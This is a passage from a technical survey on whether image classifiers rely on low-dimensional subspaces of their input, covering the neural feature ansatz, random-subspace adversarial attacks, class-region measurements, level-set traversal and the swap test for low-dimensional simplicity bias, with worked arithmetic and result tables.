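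For any direction z of length one, zᵀAz is the average squared slope along z, as Tansley, Massart and Cartis note in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks* (2025). Squared slopes cannot cancel, which is an advantage over the average Hessian, where a direction with curvature +1 for half the images and −1 for the rest looks flat. But if zᵀAz is zero, the slope along z is only known to be zero at the sampled images. A classifier strictly ignores z only if the slope along it is zero at every possible input.

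Jetley and colleagues stacked DeepFool perturbations instead of raw gradients. Where the network is nearly linear, each perturbation points along a gradient and is as long as the distance to the boundary, so images far from the boundary count for more. The perturbations then span the same subspace as the gradients, but the order of the directions can differ. The accuracy curves had the same shape as those from curvature, and the method needed little enough computation to run on ImageNet, although they had to shrink the perturbations to fit in memory. On ImageNet, accuracy levelled off at about the values in the table for images shrunk to 100 and 120 pixels.

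### What the first layer passes on

Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, connected the average gradient outer product to a network's weights. A fully connected network first multiplies the image by a weight matrix W. The squared length of Wz, or zᵀWᵀWz, measures how strongly this first layer passes on the direction z. If it is zero, the later layers never receive that direction, so the network ignores it completely.

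Their *neural feature ansatz* (an ansatz is an educated guess about the form of a solution) states that in a trained network WᵀW is proportional to A, or in later versions to a power of A. They tested it on four tasks with CelebA faces. The correlation between the entries of the two matrices was 0.970 for detecting neckties, 0.991 for rosy cheeks, 0.993 for stubble and 0.998 for smiles. One can therefore estimate which directions the first layer passes on by measuring how the network's output changes with its input, without seeing the weights.

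Radhakrishnan and colleagues argue that this explains why networks learn spurious features. Changing a feature that correlates strongly with the label changes the prediction a lot, so the ansatz implies that training will amplify that feature. In a network trained on stacked images like those of Shah and colleagues, both matrices had their largest values at the digit's pixels. In another network, trained on trucks marked with a small gold star and planes marked with a black one, the large values were almost all at the star.

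The most informative case had no planted feature. A network detected lipstick in CelebA faces with 90.79% accuracy, but both matrices highlighted the eyes. Replacing everyone's lips with those of one person lowered accuracy by only 3.66%. Replacing the eye region that the matrix had highlighted lowered it by 27.22%, to slightly above chance, which is direct evidence that the network relied on that region.

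Methods that use gradients are also less likely than others to mistake information a network merely encodes for information it relies on. *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (2026) tested this by giving each picture in FashionMNIST, a collection of small clothing pictures, one of ten colours. A linear classifier could predict the colour from the network's internal values even when the colour had nothing to do with the label. When the classifier instead used quantities based on the network's gradients, it could predict the colour only to the extent that the colour was relevant to the task.

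In 2025, Tansley and colleagues proved that the ansatz holds for networks with L purely linear layers, with WᵀW equal to A^(1/L), provided that the layers start in balance or that weight decay brings them into balance. They also gave a counterexample, a two-input ReLU network whose output is the sum of the positive parts of x₁ and x₂. Each first-layer unit depends on only one input, so the off-diagonal entries of WᵀW are zero. But the output's slopes with respect to x₁ and x₂ both equal 1 for a quarter of the inputs, so A has nonzero off-diagonal entries, and no power of A is proportional to WᵀW.

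*The Features at Convergence Theorem* (Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues, 2025) replaces the guess with an exact formula. When training with weight decay has converged, the updates from the training examples exactly cancel the decay, so WᵀW can be written as a sum over examples of the slope of the error multiplied by the input. In five-layer networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the formula generally matched the weights better than A did.

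Neither result explains how the directions get into the weights. Sonthalia, Murray and Montúfar (2025) study this for two-layer networks in *Low Rank Gradients and Where to Find Them*. Their gradient measures how the training error changes with the first-layer weights, not how a score changes with the image. They prove that, under certain assumptions about the data, this gradient is close to a matrix of rank one or two, so one training step changes the weights of all hidden units along almost the same one or two input directions.

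One of these directions is a sum of the training images weighted by the network's current errors, so it depends on the labels. The other is the direction along which the images vary most, regardless of their labels. A network may therefore respond to a direction partly because the images vary strongly along it. The theory assumes normally distributed inputs with one dominant direction, and over many steps the changes can span more than two directions. Gradients computed on MNIST and on features a pretrained network extracted from CIFAR-10 had the predicted dominant components.

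### How much the size of a subspace matters

A large subspace will contain some directions that matter, even if someone chooses it at random. A linear classifier shows how much to expect. Let its score be w · x + b, and allow changes to x only within a subspace V. The smallest change that reaches the boundary has length

|w · x + b| / ‖w_V‖,

where w_V is the projection of w onto V and the double bars denote length. If V consists of k pixels chosen at random from d, the squared length of w_V is on average k/d times that of w. The required change is therefore about √(d/k) times longer than without the restriction. With 10% of the dimensions it is about 3.2 times longer, and with 1% it is 10 times longer.

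Real networks follow this rule closely. In *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023) attacked networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet within random subspaces, varying the subspace dimension k relative to the input dimension d. When they limited the length of the perturbation to ε, the success rate depended almost entirely on ε√(k/d). When they instead limited the change to each input value to ε, it depended on ε × k/d. Success fell substantially only when k was below about 10% of d.

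An attack that succeeds within a random subspace with a tenth of the input dimensions therefore doesn't show that those directions are special. By the same rule, a random subspace with half the dimensions would capture about 71% of the length of a typical gradient, and an attacker confined to it would need changes only 1.4 times as long as an unrestricted attacker would. If a flat subspace of that size has almost no effect on the scores, it is very far from random. *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries* (2020) adds that measurements in random subspaces can hide such differences. Every random subspace overlaps somewhat with the directions that separate the classes and so looks moderately sensitive.

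A subspace's alignment with the gradients matters as well as its size, as Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert show in *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (2022). They prove lower limits on the share of inputs that an attacker can push across the boundary by moving only within a given subspace. A random subspace of k dimensions captures about √(k/d) of a gradient's length. The top k eigenvectors of the gradients' covariance matrix, which is closely related to A, capture roughly √s, where s is the k largest eigenvalues' share of the total. If the ten largest eigenvalues accounted for half the total on CIFAR-10, their eigenvectors would capture about 71% of a typical gradient's length, compared with 6% for ten random directions.

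In a network trained to tell the digits 0 and 8 apart, Dohmatob and colleagues found one eigenvalue much larger than all the others. As they added more of the corresponding pattern to new images, the share of images for which the network's answer changed grew rapidly.

### Unfamiliar images and rare directions

High accuracy in the projection test is easier to interpret than low accuracy, because it shows that the projected images kept enough information for the network to classify them correctly. Low accuracy could mean either that the projection removed information the network needed or that the projected images were too unlike its training images.

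Training on degraded images can greatly improve a network's accuracy on them. In *Dropping Pixels for Adversarial Robustness* (2019), networks whose training included images with 90% of the pixels removed classified such images with about 80% accuracy. Radhakrishnan and colleagues kept only the 2% of pixels in CelebA faces with the largest values in WᵀW and trained new networks on them, and accuracy rose on many tasks. Retraining avoids testing a network on unfamiliar images, but it only tests whether the remaining pixels contain enough information for a new network. The original network may still have relied on other pixels.

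A slope also doesn't measure how much the images differ along its direction. If a score has slope 5 along a direction in which images typically differ by 0.1, that direction changes the score by about 0.5. A direction with slope 1 and typical differences of 10 changes the score by about 10, but ranks lower by slope. *Explaining high-dimensional text classifiers* (2023) describes an extreme case from theoretical work by Melamed and colleagues. When all the training data lie in a subspace, a trained network can still have large gradients at right angles to it, left almost unchanged from its random initialization. The network is sensitive to those directions even though it never used them to tell training examples apart.

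Jetley and colleagues found that subspaces in which small perturbations succeed also tend to retain more of the image. Some of the advantage of curved directions over flat ones may therefore come from preserving more of the image. A comparison with principal components would help to separate this effect from that of curvature, but the four selections Jetley and colleagues tested do not include them. *Active Subspace of Neural Networks* (2019) explains that principal components come from the covariance of the inputs, while gradient methods use the covariance of the gradients. The test Jetley and colleagues used also always fills the discarded directions with average values, whereas the swap test in a later section fills them with content from another image.

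Finally, a direction can have a small average slope and still matter a great deal for a few inputs. Boix-Adsera and colleagues built an example with four input variables and the target 0.02x₁x₂ + x₃x₄. Almost every training input is (1, 1, 0, 0), where the slopes along x₃ and x₄ are zero. One in 100,000 is a random combination of 0s, 1s and 2s. The average squared slope is 0.0004 along x₁ but only about 0.00002 along x₃, even though the coefficient of x₃x₄ is 50 times larger. The trained network weighted x₃ and x₄ more heavily, and the similarity of its weights to A was below 0.068, where 1 is a perfect match. Projecting onto the top eigenvector of A would hardly affect the average error but would ruin the predictions for the rare inputs. Photographs that break a spurious correlation, such as waterbirds on land, are also a minority, so an average over all images gives them little weight.

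## Measuring how large a set of images gets the same answer

The projection test removes part of a photograph and checks whether the network's answer stays the same. Other experiments start with an answer, such as "frog", and search for inputs that produce it. If a network's answer doesn't depend on most directions in input space, the network should answer "frog" for an enormous range of inputs, most of which look nothing like a frog.

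### Searching random slices of the input space

Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022), in *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, study the set of all inputs to which a network gives a class more than a chosen probability, usually 50%. This set is the *class region* below. To measure its size, they search random slices of the input space. A slice consists of a starting image x₀ plus every combination of d random directions:

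x = x₀ + θ₁v₁ + … + θ_d v_d

The procedure has four steps:

1. Pick a training image from some other class as x₀, and draw d random directions at right angles to one another.
2. Adjust the numbers θ₁ to θ_d by gradient descent to make the target class as probable as possible. The network's weights stay fixed.
3. Repeat this ten times with new images and directions, and do the same for many values of d.
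4. Fit a curve to the probabilities reached, and read off d*, the slice dimension at which the curve crosses 50%.

Counting dimensions converts d* into a measure of a class region's size. Two randomly placed flat sets in a D-dimensional space generally meet if their dimensions add up to at least D, and otherwise generally miss. In three dimensions, for example, two lines usually miss each other, but a line and a plane usually meet. So if slices need dimension d* to hit a class region, the region behaves like a flat set of dimension D − d*. Fort and colleagues call D − d* the region's effective dimension.

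For a ResNet-20 with over 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10, every class region had an effective dimension above 3,000 out of 3,072, so d* was below 72. The photographs within a class vary along far fewer dimensions, with about 98 principal components accounting for 90% of their variance. Fort and colleagues set no limit on the size of the changes, so their search can end far from the starting image. Godfrey and colleagues did limit the size of the changes in their attacks within random subspaces.

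Effective dimension is not dimension in the usual sense. A class region normally has all 3,072 dimensions, because a small enough step in any direction from a point inside it stays inside. The slices measure how large the region looks from x₀. For example, take a ball of radius r whose centre is at distance R from x₀. A random slice of dimension d covers a share d/D of that squared distance on average, so it hits the ball when

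R²(1 − d/D) ≤ r², or d ≥ D(1 − r²/R²).

If R is twice r, a slice in CIFAR-10's input space needs 2,304 dimensions, which gives the ball an effective dimension of only 768.

### What the slice dimension reveals about dependence

Suppose a network's answer depends only on the input's projection onto a subspace U of dimension k. Moving within a slice changes this projection by some combination of the projections of v₁ to v_d onto U. If d is at least k, those projections almost certainly span U, because random directions would have to line up by coincidence to leave a gap. Some choice of θ₁ to θ_d therefore produces any projection onto U, and with it any answer the network can give. Almost every slice of dimension k reaches every class, so

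d* ≤ k.

The slice dimension is thus a lower bound on the number of directions the answer depends on. This assumes that gradient descent finds the class whenever the slice contains it. If the search gets stuck, the measured d* is too high and could exceed k.

The bound can also be very loose. A rule that labels points in a 3,072-dimensional ball "inside" and all others "outside" depends on all 3,072 directions, but d* for "outside" is 1 because every line from a point in the ball leads out of it. A d* below 72 therefore rules out very little for the ResNet, which could depend on a few dozen directions or on all 3,072. A network with k = 50 would have class regions of effective dimension 3,022 or more, but finding such regions does not show that k is small.

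### Larger regions in better networks

A larger class region means that the network gives the same answer to more inputs. Fort and colleagues mostly found larger regions in networks that generalise better. The regions grew when the researchers increased the training set from 250 images to 50,000, and again when they added altered copies of the images. Wider networks also had larger regions. Networks that had memorised randomly shuffled labels, and so could not generalise, had smaller ones.

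They also trained WideResNets of eleven widths from 15 random starts each. The networks with larger regions lost less accuracy when the test images contained random noise or other corruptions.

This suggests that a network's insensitivity to some changes in an image is not always a defect. Training a network on altered copies of a photograph teaches it to give them all the same label, which enlarges the set of images that get that label and is usually what people want. But the evidence is a correlation, so it does not show that enlarging these sets would by itself improve a network.

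Ensembles were the exception, with better accuracy but smaller regions. An average of several networks' probabilities is high only where most of them agree, so the ensemble's region is roughly the overlap of its members' regions. The overlap of flat sets generally lacks as many dimensions as the sets lack in total. If three networks each had a d* of 30, their ensemble would have a d* of about 90. Measurements on small ensembles followed this rule well.

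Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, found a trend in the other direction. They start from random noise, follow the gradient until the network is 90% confident in a class, and collect many such images. They then compute the participation ratio,

(λ₁ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_D²),

where the λs are the variances of the images along their principal components. The ratio is D if the images vary equally in all directions and 1 if they vary along a single line.

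A standard WideResNet had a ratio of about 3,060 on CIFAR-10. Photographs of a single class had a ratio of about 10, although the 2022 paper had reported 260. Networks that were harder to fool with adversarial attacks had lower ratios, down to about 250 for the most robust. A few of the images from these networks resembled horses, dogs or deer, while those from the standard network looked like noise.

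The two trends are compatible because the 2022 paper compared networks' robustness to random corruption, while the 2026 paper compared their robustness to deliberate attacks, mostly using networks trained to resist them.

However, the figure of 3,060 is less informative than it looks, because a million images of pure noise would have a ratio of about 3,063 by the same formula. A standard network becomes confident after only a small change to a noise image, so the images keep nearly the ratio they started with. The result shows that almost any random image is close to one that the network confidently classifies as "cat", but it doesn't show what the rest of the "cat" region is like.

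A control experiment with CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text, fits this reading. Salvatore and colleagues obtained ratios above 135,000, out of a possible 150,528, both for descriptions such as "a photo of a bedroom" and for a string of random letters.

### From a goose to a terrier

Class regions also contain recognisable pictures of other things. *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* (Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues, 2023) introduced level-set traversal, an algorithm for finding them. It starts from a source image, such as a goose, and moves towards a target image, such as a Scottish terrier, while keeping the network's confidence in "goose" nearly constant.

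If confidence stays constant along a path, its slope in the direction of travel is zero, so the path is at right angles to the gradient at every point. The algorithm approximates such a path in small steps:

1. Compute Δ, the difference between the target and the current image.
2. Compute g, the gradient of the error for the label "goose", and remove the part of Δ that is parallel to it. This leaves Δ − (Δ·g / g·g)g.
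3. Move the image by 1% of what is left.
4. Add a small change in the direction that lowers the error, of at most 0.002 per pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1. This makes up for confidence lost because the path is curved.
5. Stop if confidence has fallen more than 0.2 below its starting value. Otherwise repeat, up to 400 times.

Balasubramanian and colleagues ran this on about 1,000 ImageNet photographs with five targets each. In the table, "distance" is the root-mean-square difference between the final image and the target. The other columns show the model's average confidence in the source's class on the source itself, along straight lines from the source to the final images, and across triangles formed by the source and two final images. DeiT-S is a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches.

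| Network | Training | Distance | Source | Lines | Triangles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Normal | 0.008 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.56 |
| ResNet-50 | Adversarial | 0.029 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| DeiT-S | Normal | 0.011 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| DeiT-S | Adversarial | 0.046 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.59 |

A distance of 0.008 is about two steps on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255, so the final image looks just like the terrier. The normally trained ResNet-50 still classifies it as a goose with high confidence, as it does mixtures of the two images all along the line between them.

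The step sizes help explain why straight lines work. Without any constraint, moving 1% of the remaining distance 300 times would leave 4.9% of the gap. In a separate run on 500 images, the distance fell from 0.141 after 100 steps to 0.008 after 400, which is 5.7% of the earlier value. Removing the part of each step parallel to the gradient therefore hardly slows the image's approach to the terrier. The path is close to a straight line to the terrier, plus a faint pattern that keeps the classifier's answer at "goose".

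The final image is in effect a terrier with an adversarial perturbation. The network still labels the unaltered terrier correctly, so it is not strictly insensitive to the difference between a goose and a terrier, but a faint pattern is enough to outweigh that difference.

Balasubramanian and colleagues found a different pattern for ordinary adversarial examples, which they made by altering images so that ResNet-50 assigned them to a target class. Along straight lines from these images to real photographs of that class, the model's confidence in the class was high at both ends but fell to nearly zero in between.

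In *Input Space Mode Connectivity in Deep Neural Networks*, Vrabel, Shem-Ur and colleagues (2024) showed that such a barrier can be bypassed. They took the point with the highest error on the line, changed it slightly to lower the error, and repeated this wherever a new barrier appeared. They also report such paths in networks with random weights, and attribute them to the geometry of high-dimensional spaces. A path between two very different images is therefore weak evidence about what a network has learned.

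### How adversarial training changes the regions

Adversarial training raised ResNet-50's average confidence across the triangles from 0.56 to 0.83, even though the network's confidence in the source images fell. Part of this increase could be because the final images were less like their targets. When Balasubramanian and colleagues stopped the normally trained network after 200 steps, its triangle confidence was 0.70 instead of 0.56. But its images were then 0.052 away from their targets, farther than the adversarially trained network's 0.029, so distance cannot explain the whole increase.

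On CIFAR-10, three adversarially trained networks were more confident about the mixtures (triangle confidences of 0.79 to 0.89) than about the source photographs (0.63 to 0.75). DeiT-S fits the pattern less clearly, because its triangle confidence fell after adversarial training and its final images kept visible traces of the source.

Training a network to withstand small changes can thus make it insensitive to large changes that matter. Balasubramanian and colleagues cite an attack by Florian Tramèr and colleagues on a network that was mathematically guaranteed to keep its correct answer for 87% of handwritten digits if no pixel changed by more than 0.4. Changes within that limit could make people see a different digit, and the network's answers then matched people's only 60% of the time.

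Such tests depend on knowing how people would label the altered image. *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023) found that an algorithm from earlier work assigned incorrect labels, and used human judgements instead. Training on both kinds of altered image together, rather than one after the other, gave relatively high robustness to both.

### Different pictures with identical logits

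Level-set traversal controls the confidence in one class but lets the other scores change. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) kept every logit fixed in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*.

One image classifier uses an invertible network, which discards no information. The network converts an image of d values into another list of d values, from which the image can be recovered exactly. For a task with C classes, C of the output values serve as logits, and the classifier does not use the rest. Its error rate on ImageNet was 29.5%, close to the 30.4% of a ResNet-18.

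Jacobsen and colleagues then combined the logits of one image with the unused values of another and ran the network backwards. The resulting image looks like the second, apart from occasional coloured blotches, but has exactly the same logits as the first, so the network gives it the first image's probabilities for all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

An ordinary network has no exact inverse, so for a ResNet-152, Jacobsen and colleagues adjusted the pixels of one image over 3,000 steps until its logits nearly matched those of a second image. The adjusted image still resembled the first. This procedure is also an adversarial attack, aimed at all the logits at once and with no limit on the size of the change. They point out that the adjusted image can illustrate two faults. The network is too sensitive because it gives the adjusted image different logits from the first image, which it resembles, and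 too insensitive because it gives nearly the same logits to the second image, which looks different.

Some insensitivity of this kind is unavoidable, because fixing 1,000 logits puts only 1,000 conditions on 150,528 pixel values, which generally leaves about 149,500 degrees of freedom. The directions that leave the logits unchanged can differ from image to image, so this freedom does not imply that the classifier depends only on a low-dimensional subspace of the input. Surprisingly, though, the freedom is enough to replace everything a person would use to recognise the picture.

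The unused values also encoded the digit. On MNIST, a new classifier trained on them alone had a test error of 0.34%, compared with 0.39% for the network's own logits. Jacobsen and colleagues argue that the network left this evidence unused because the standard training loss rewards predicting the label but not using all the evidence.

Jacobsen and colleagues illustrate the danger with a rule that ignores one direction. Suppose points lie on one of two spheres in 100 dimensions, with radii 1 and 10, and the rule measures a point's length from only its first 99 coordinates. For random points, the missing coordinate contributes about 1% of the squared length, so the rule is almost always right. But increasing that coordinate can move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the answer. They tested a rule of this kind and found perfect accuracy on ordinary data.

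As a remedy, they train a second classifier to predict the label from the unused values, and train the main network to make that prediction fail. On MNIST, the main network's test error stayed about the same, at 0.38%, while the second classifier's rose to 27.7%. After this training, combining the logits of one digit with the unused values of another changed only the digit's style.

The remedy also reduced reliance on planted shortcuts. In one test, the position of a single added pixel revealed the class of every training image, but the test images lacked this pixel. The invertible network's error was 57.1% with the standard loss and 34.7% with the new one. When the shortcut was a background texture, randomised in the test images, the error fell from 73.7% to 60.0%, so the network evidently still relied heavily on the texture.

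### Tests on later networks

*Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) summarises experiments that Feather and colleagues published in 2023 on more than a dozen vision networks. They generated images that produced the same internal values as a photograph at a chosen layer. People could recognise some of the images matched at early layers, but those matched at deep layers looked like noise, and people classified them at close to chance. Adversarial training made the images more recognisable than the other methods tested did, but not fully recognisable.

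When the changes are kept small enough, such images act like ordinary adversarial examples. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) limited the changes to about 0.03 per pixel value, and the resulting images often caused misclassification.

Matching internal values may also understate how much an image can change without affecting a network's response. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) instead searches for images whose internal values differ as much as possible from those of a reference photograph while the response stays the same. At every layer tested, these images were farther from the reference than other photographs of the same class were.

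## Swapping features outside a small subspace

Jacobsen and colleagues built images that had the logits of one photograph and the appearance of another, but their result didn't show that classifiers depend on a fixed subspace. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, make a similar swap using the same subspace for every image. They also define low-dimensional dependence without using a list of features, so researchers can test for it on ordinary photographs.

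### A definition with three conditions

Let f be a trained classifier whose inputs are lists of d numbers. Let P be the projection onto a subspace of dimension k, and P⊥ the projection onto its orthogonal complement. The classifier shows what Morwani and colleagues call LD-SB, or low-dimensional simplicity bias, if some P meets three conditions:

- **Small rank:** k is much smaller than d.
- **Swap:** for two randomly drawn inputs x and x′, f gives the mixture Px + P⊥x′ the same label as x with probability at least 1 − ε₁.
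- **Retraining:** a new model trained on P⊥x alone has an accuracy within ε₂ of f's.

Both ε₁ and ε₂ should be small.

The "bright" classifier from the introduction, which checks whether the first two pixels add up to more than 5, satisfies the swap condition exactly. For example, x = (4, 2, 5) is bright and x′ = (1, 3, 9) is dark. If P projects onto (1, 1, 0), then Px is (3, 3, 0) and P⊥x′ is (−1, 1, 9). The mixture is (2, 4, 9), whose first two pixels add up to 6, so it is bright like x.

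This test is harder than the one Jetley and colleagues used, which filled the discarded directions with average values. The input x′ often belongs to another class, so if the classifier uses those directions, they will shift its prediction towards the wrong label.

Every linear classifier with few classes meets the first two conditions, and a classifier that ignores only camera noise can meet them too. Only the retraining condition shows that the classifier ignored useful evidence.

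Despite the name, the definition doesn't measure simplicity. The evidence in the complement must be about as predictive as the evidence in the subspace, but it doesn't have to be more complex.

### Why a very wide network settles on one coordinate

Morwani and colleagues prove that some networks must meet all three conditions. Their theorem covers two-class data with these properties:

1. Within each class, the coordinates are independent of one another.
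2. The coordinate x₁ is at least γ in the positive class and at most −γ in the negative class, where γ is at least 1. A single threshold at zero therefore separates the classes.
3. No other coordinate allows this. Each can be 0 in the negative class and both −1 and +1 in the positive class.
4. At least one of the other coordinates still separates the classes perfectly, with a more complicated rule.

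The three-slab features of Shah and colleagues fit this description. Their theorem mainly concerned one linear and one non-linear coordinate, while this one allows any number of non-linear coordinates and many more distributions.

The network has one hidden layer with infinitely many units. Each unit computes a × max(0, w·x + b), and the output is the average over all units. Earlier work by Chizat and Bach showed that if training converges and some technical conditions hold, it ends at the *maximum-margin* network. Among networks in which each unit's vector (w, b, a) has length one, this is the network whose lowest score for the correct answer, over all examples, is highest.

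Morwani and colleagues work out what this network is. Half of its units are copies of one unit, half are copies of another, and both kinds respond only to x₁. With γ = 1, the network computes

f(x) = 0.354 × [max(0, (x₁ + 1)/2) − max(0, (1 − x₁)/2)],

where 0.354 is √2/4. An example with x₁ = 1 scores 0.354, one with x₁ = −1 scores −0.354, and one with x₁ = 3 scores 0.71. The other coordinates do not appear in the formula at all, so swapping them never changes the output, and k is 1.

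The proof uses the fact that a network's lowest score can't exceed its average score on any set of examples. Here, half the weight goes to a negative example with x₁ = −γ and zeros everywhere else, and the other half is spread over positive examples with x₁ = γ and every combination of −1 and +1 in the remaining coordinates. On this set, no unit can average more than √(1 + γ²)/4, and only the two kinds of unit in the formula reach that value. A weight on x₂ would raise a unit's input for half of the positive examples and lower it for the other half. It would also use up some of the unit's fixed length, which would raise the average more as a weight on x₁.

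The resulting rule is much easier to fool than it needs to be. Suppose there are 100 other coordinates and γ = 1. A positive example from the set above differs from the negative one by 2 in x₁ and by 1 in each of the others, so the two are √104, or about 10.2, apart. A classifier that picks the class of the nearest example would give the same answer after any change shorter than about 5.1. The trained network changes its answer when x₁ drops from 1 to just below 0, a change of length just over 1.

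The theorem assumes that γ is at least 1, so the classes are at least 2 apart along x₁, while they are at most 1 apart along any other coordinate. The linear feature is therefore larger as well as simpler, and we can't tell from the theorem which of the two matters. Hermann and colleagues found that size alone can make a network rely on a feature more.

### Rich and lazy training

The theorem assumes *rich* training, in which the network's initial output is tiny. The weights must then change a lot to fit the data, and the first layer's units turn towards directions useful for the task. When the initial output is larger, training is *lazy*, meaning the weights barely move from their random values, so the first layer learns almost nothing about which directions matter. The network then behaves like a kernel machine, which classifies a new input by comparing it with the training examples, using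 a similarity measure fixed in advance.

Morwani and colleagues prove a narrower theorem for the lazy case, using a dataset in which x₁ is exactly γ or −γ. The other coordinates are all 0 for the negative class and each −1 or +1 for the positive class. If γ is at least 7 but small compared with √d, and d is large enough, swapping the other coordinates between examples never changes the predicted label.

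The proof also reveals a weakness of the swap test, since a network can pass it while still using the other coordinates. The proof implies that at x₁ = −γ/2, a value that never occurs in the data, the network classifies the input as positive if the other coordinates come from a positive example and as negative if they come from a negative one. The network passes the test because x₁ is always far enough from zero in the data to outweigh the other coordinates.

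In practice, training stops after a finite time and never reaches a weight matrix that uses exactly k directions. Morwani and colleagues therefore measure the *effective rank* of the first layer's weights. If σ₁, σ₂ and so on are the singular values of the weight matrix, and pᵢ is σᵢ² divided by the sum of all the squares, then

effective rank = exp(−p₁ ln p₁ − p₂ ln p₂ − …).

Two equal singular values give an effective rank of 2. If one singular value makes up 90% of the total and the other 10%, the effective rank is 1.38.

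In the rich regime, effective rank fell steeply during training, so Morwani and colleagues define P as the projection onto the k directions with the largest singular values. The first layer passes on these directions most strongly.

In the lazy regime, effective rank stayed high, and they had to search for P. They kept the network's weights fixed and adjusted P to minimise the average, over the training examples, of

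L(f(Px), y) + λ L(f(P⊥x), uniform),

where L is the usual classification error (cross-entropy) and λ sets the balance between the two terms. The first term is low when the network classifies the projected input correctly. The second is low when it gives all classes equal probability on the complement. The search succeeded, so a network can have a weight matrix of high rank and still depend mostly on a few directions.

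### Results on ResNet features

For the experiments, Morwani and colleagues froze a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, which turns each image into 2,048 features. They then trained a head on these features, with one hidden layer of 100 units, or 8,000 units for the full ImageNet task. Each input x in the definition is one image's list of features.

Imagenette consists of ten ImageNet classes that are fairly easy to tell apart, and its binary version has only two, tench (a fish) and English springer (a dog). The other datasets are Waterbirds, the MNIST-CIFAR stacked images and ImageNet. Each mixture combines the part of x inside the subspace with the part of x′ outside it. The two middle columns of the table show how often the mixture's label differs from that of x and from that of x′.

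| Dataset | Regime | k | Differs from x (%) | Differs from x′ (%) | Accuracy, original head (%) | Accuracy, retrained head (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary Imagenette | Rich | 1 | 6.35 | 47.02 | 93.35 | 91.35 |
| Imagenette | Rich | 10 | 12.04 | 89.88 | 79.67 | 71.93 |
| Waterbirds | Rich | 3 | 6.78 | 35.96 | 90.29 | 89.92 |
| MNIST-CIFAR | Rich | 1 | 5.41 | 45.15 | 99.69 | 98.95 |
| ImageNet | Rich | 150 | 13.05 | 99.76 | 72.02 | 69.63 |
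| Binary Imagenette | Lazy | 1 | 5.50 | 47.70 | 93.09 | 91.77 |
| Imagenette | Lazy | 15 | 11.25 | 89.75 | 80.31 | 77.34 |
| Waterbirds | Lazy | 6 | 20.74 | 45.96 | 90.40 | 89.50 |
| MNIST-CIFAR | Lazy | 2 | 0.53 | 49.83 | 99.74 | 98.54 |
| ImageNet | Lazy | 200 | 18.20 | 99.74 | 72.60 | 72.07 |

The model usually gives the mixture the label of x, and a head retrained without the subspace usually does nearly as well. The largest drop in accuracy is almost eight points, on Imagenette in the rich regime.

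If the complement had no influence, the mixture's label would differ from that of x′ as often as the labels of two random images differ. For ten equally common classes, that is 90% of the time, which matches Imagenette. In Waterbirds, about 23% of the birds are waterbirds, so two random images have different labels 2 × 0.23 × 0.77 = 35% of the time. The 36% in the rich regime is therefore about what we would expect if the complement hardly mattered, even though it is lower than in the other datasets.

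The same arithmetic gives two exceptions. On MNIST-CIFAR in the rich regime, if the two classes are equally common, the mixture loses the label of x in about 10% of pairs with different labels, but in under 1% of pairs with the same label. The complement therefore still has some effect when it disagrees with the subspace. On Waterbirds in the lazy regime, the mixture's label differs from that of x′ 46% of the time, well above 35%. Here the mixing itself probably changes the head's output, whatever the class of x′, because mixtures can be unlike anything the head was trained on. For example, a mixture can have negative features, which a ResNet-50 never produces.

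The logits changed more than the labels did, so the subspace nearly determines the predicted label but not the head's confidence in it. The difference between the mixture's logits and x's logits was 16% to 39% of the length of x's logits in the rich regime, and 25% to 56% in the lazy regime.

The Imagenette accuracies are oddly low. The backbone learned these ten classes during its original training, and the same features gave 72% accuracy when the head chose among all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Accuracy on ten easy classes should be far above 80%, and 93% is also low for telling a fish from a dog. Morwani and colleagues don't explain this. The initial scale of the weights is an unlikely cause, because both regimes gave similar figures. The images may have been prepared in a way that doesn't suit the backbone, but that is only a guess. Until someone finds the reason, the two Imagenette results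 deserve less weight than the others.

### How small the subspaces are

A linear head can depend on at most one direction for the two-class datasets, nine for Imagenette and 999 for ImageNet. In the rich regime, the subspaces have 1, 3 and 1 dimensions for the two-class datasets and 10 for Imagenette. On these four datasets, the network therefore depends on at least as many directions as a linear classifier could, so a rank as small as three out of 2,048 is not a sign of an unusual bias.

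For these datasets, 2,048 is also the wrong number to compare the ranks with. A first layer with 100 units can pass on at most 100 directions, so the choice of head excluded at least 95% of the feature space before training began. The paper gives no rule for choosing k, so the ranks in the table are only sizes that worked, and a smaller subspace might have done almost as well.

The ImageNet result is different because a subspace of 150 dimensions preserved 87% of the labels, although even a linear head could have used 999. This low dimension could come from the features as much as from the head. Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023) found in *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations* that, for large enough k, a linear classifier trained on k randomly chosen features from a pre-trained network did about as well as one trained on the top k principal components. Running the swap test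 on the top 150 principal components would show how much of the ImageNet result comes from the variation in the features and how much comes from the head.

These results concern directions in the backbone's feature space, not in pixel space. The backbone is highly non-linear, so a single feature direction can depend on every pixel in a complicated way. The experiments show that a head uses few of the features it receives, but not whether a whole ResNet-50 depends on few directions in its input images.

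The pattern seems weaker in deeper heads. Morwani and colleagues trained ReLU networks of depth two and three on the same features and tracked the effective rank of their weight matrices. The effective rank still fell during training, but less in the early layers, which determine which input directions get through. The researchers did not report swap tests for these networks, and the theorem doesn't cover them because nobody has worked out exactly which solution training converges to in a deeper network.

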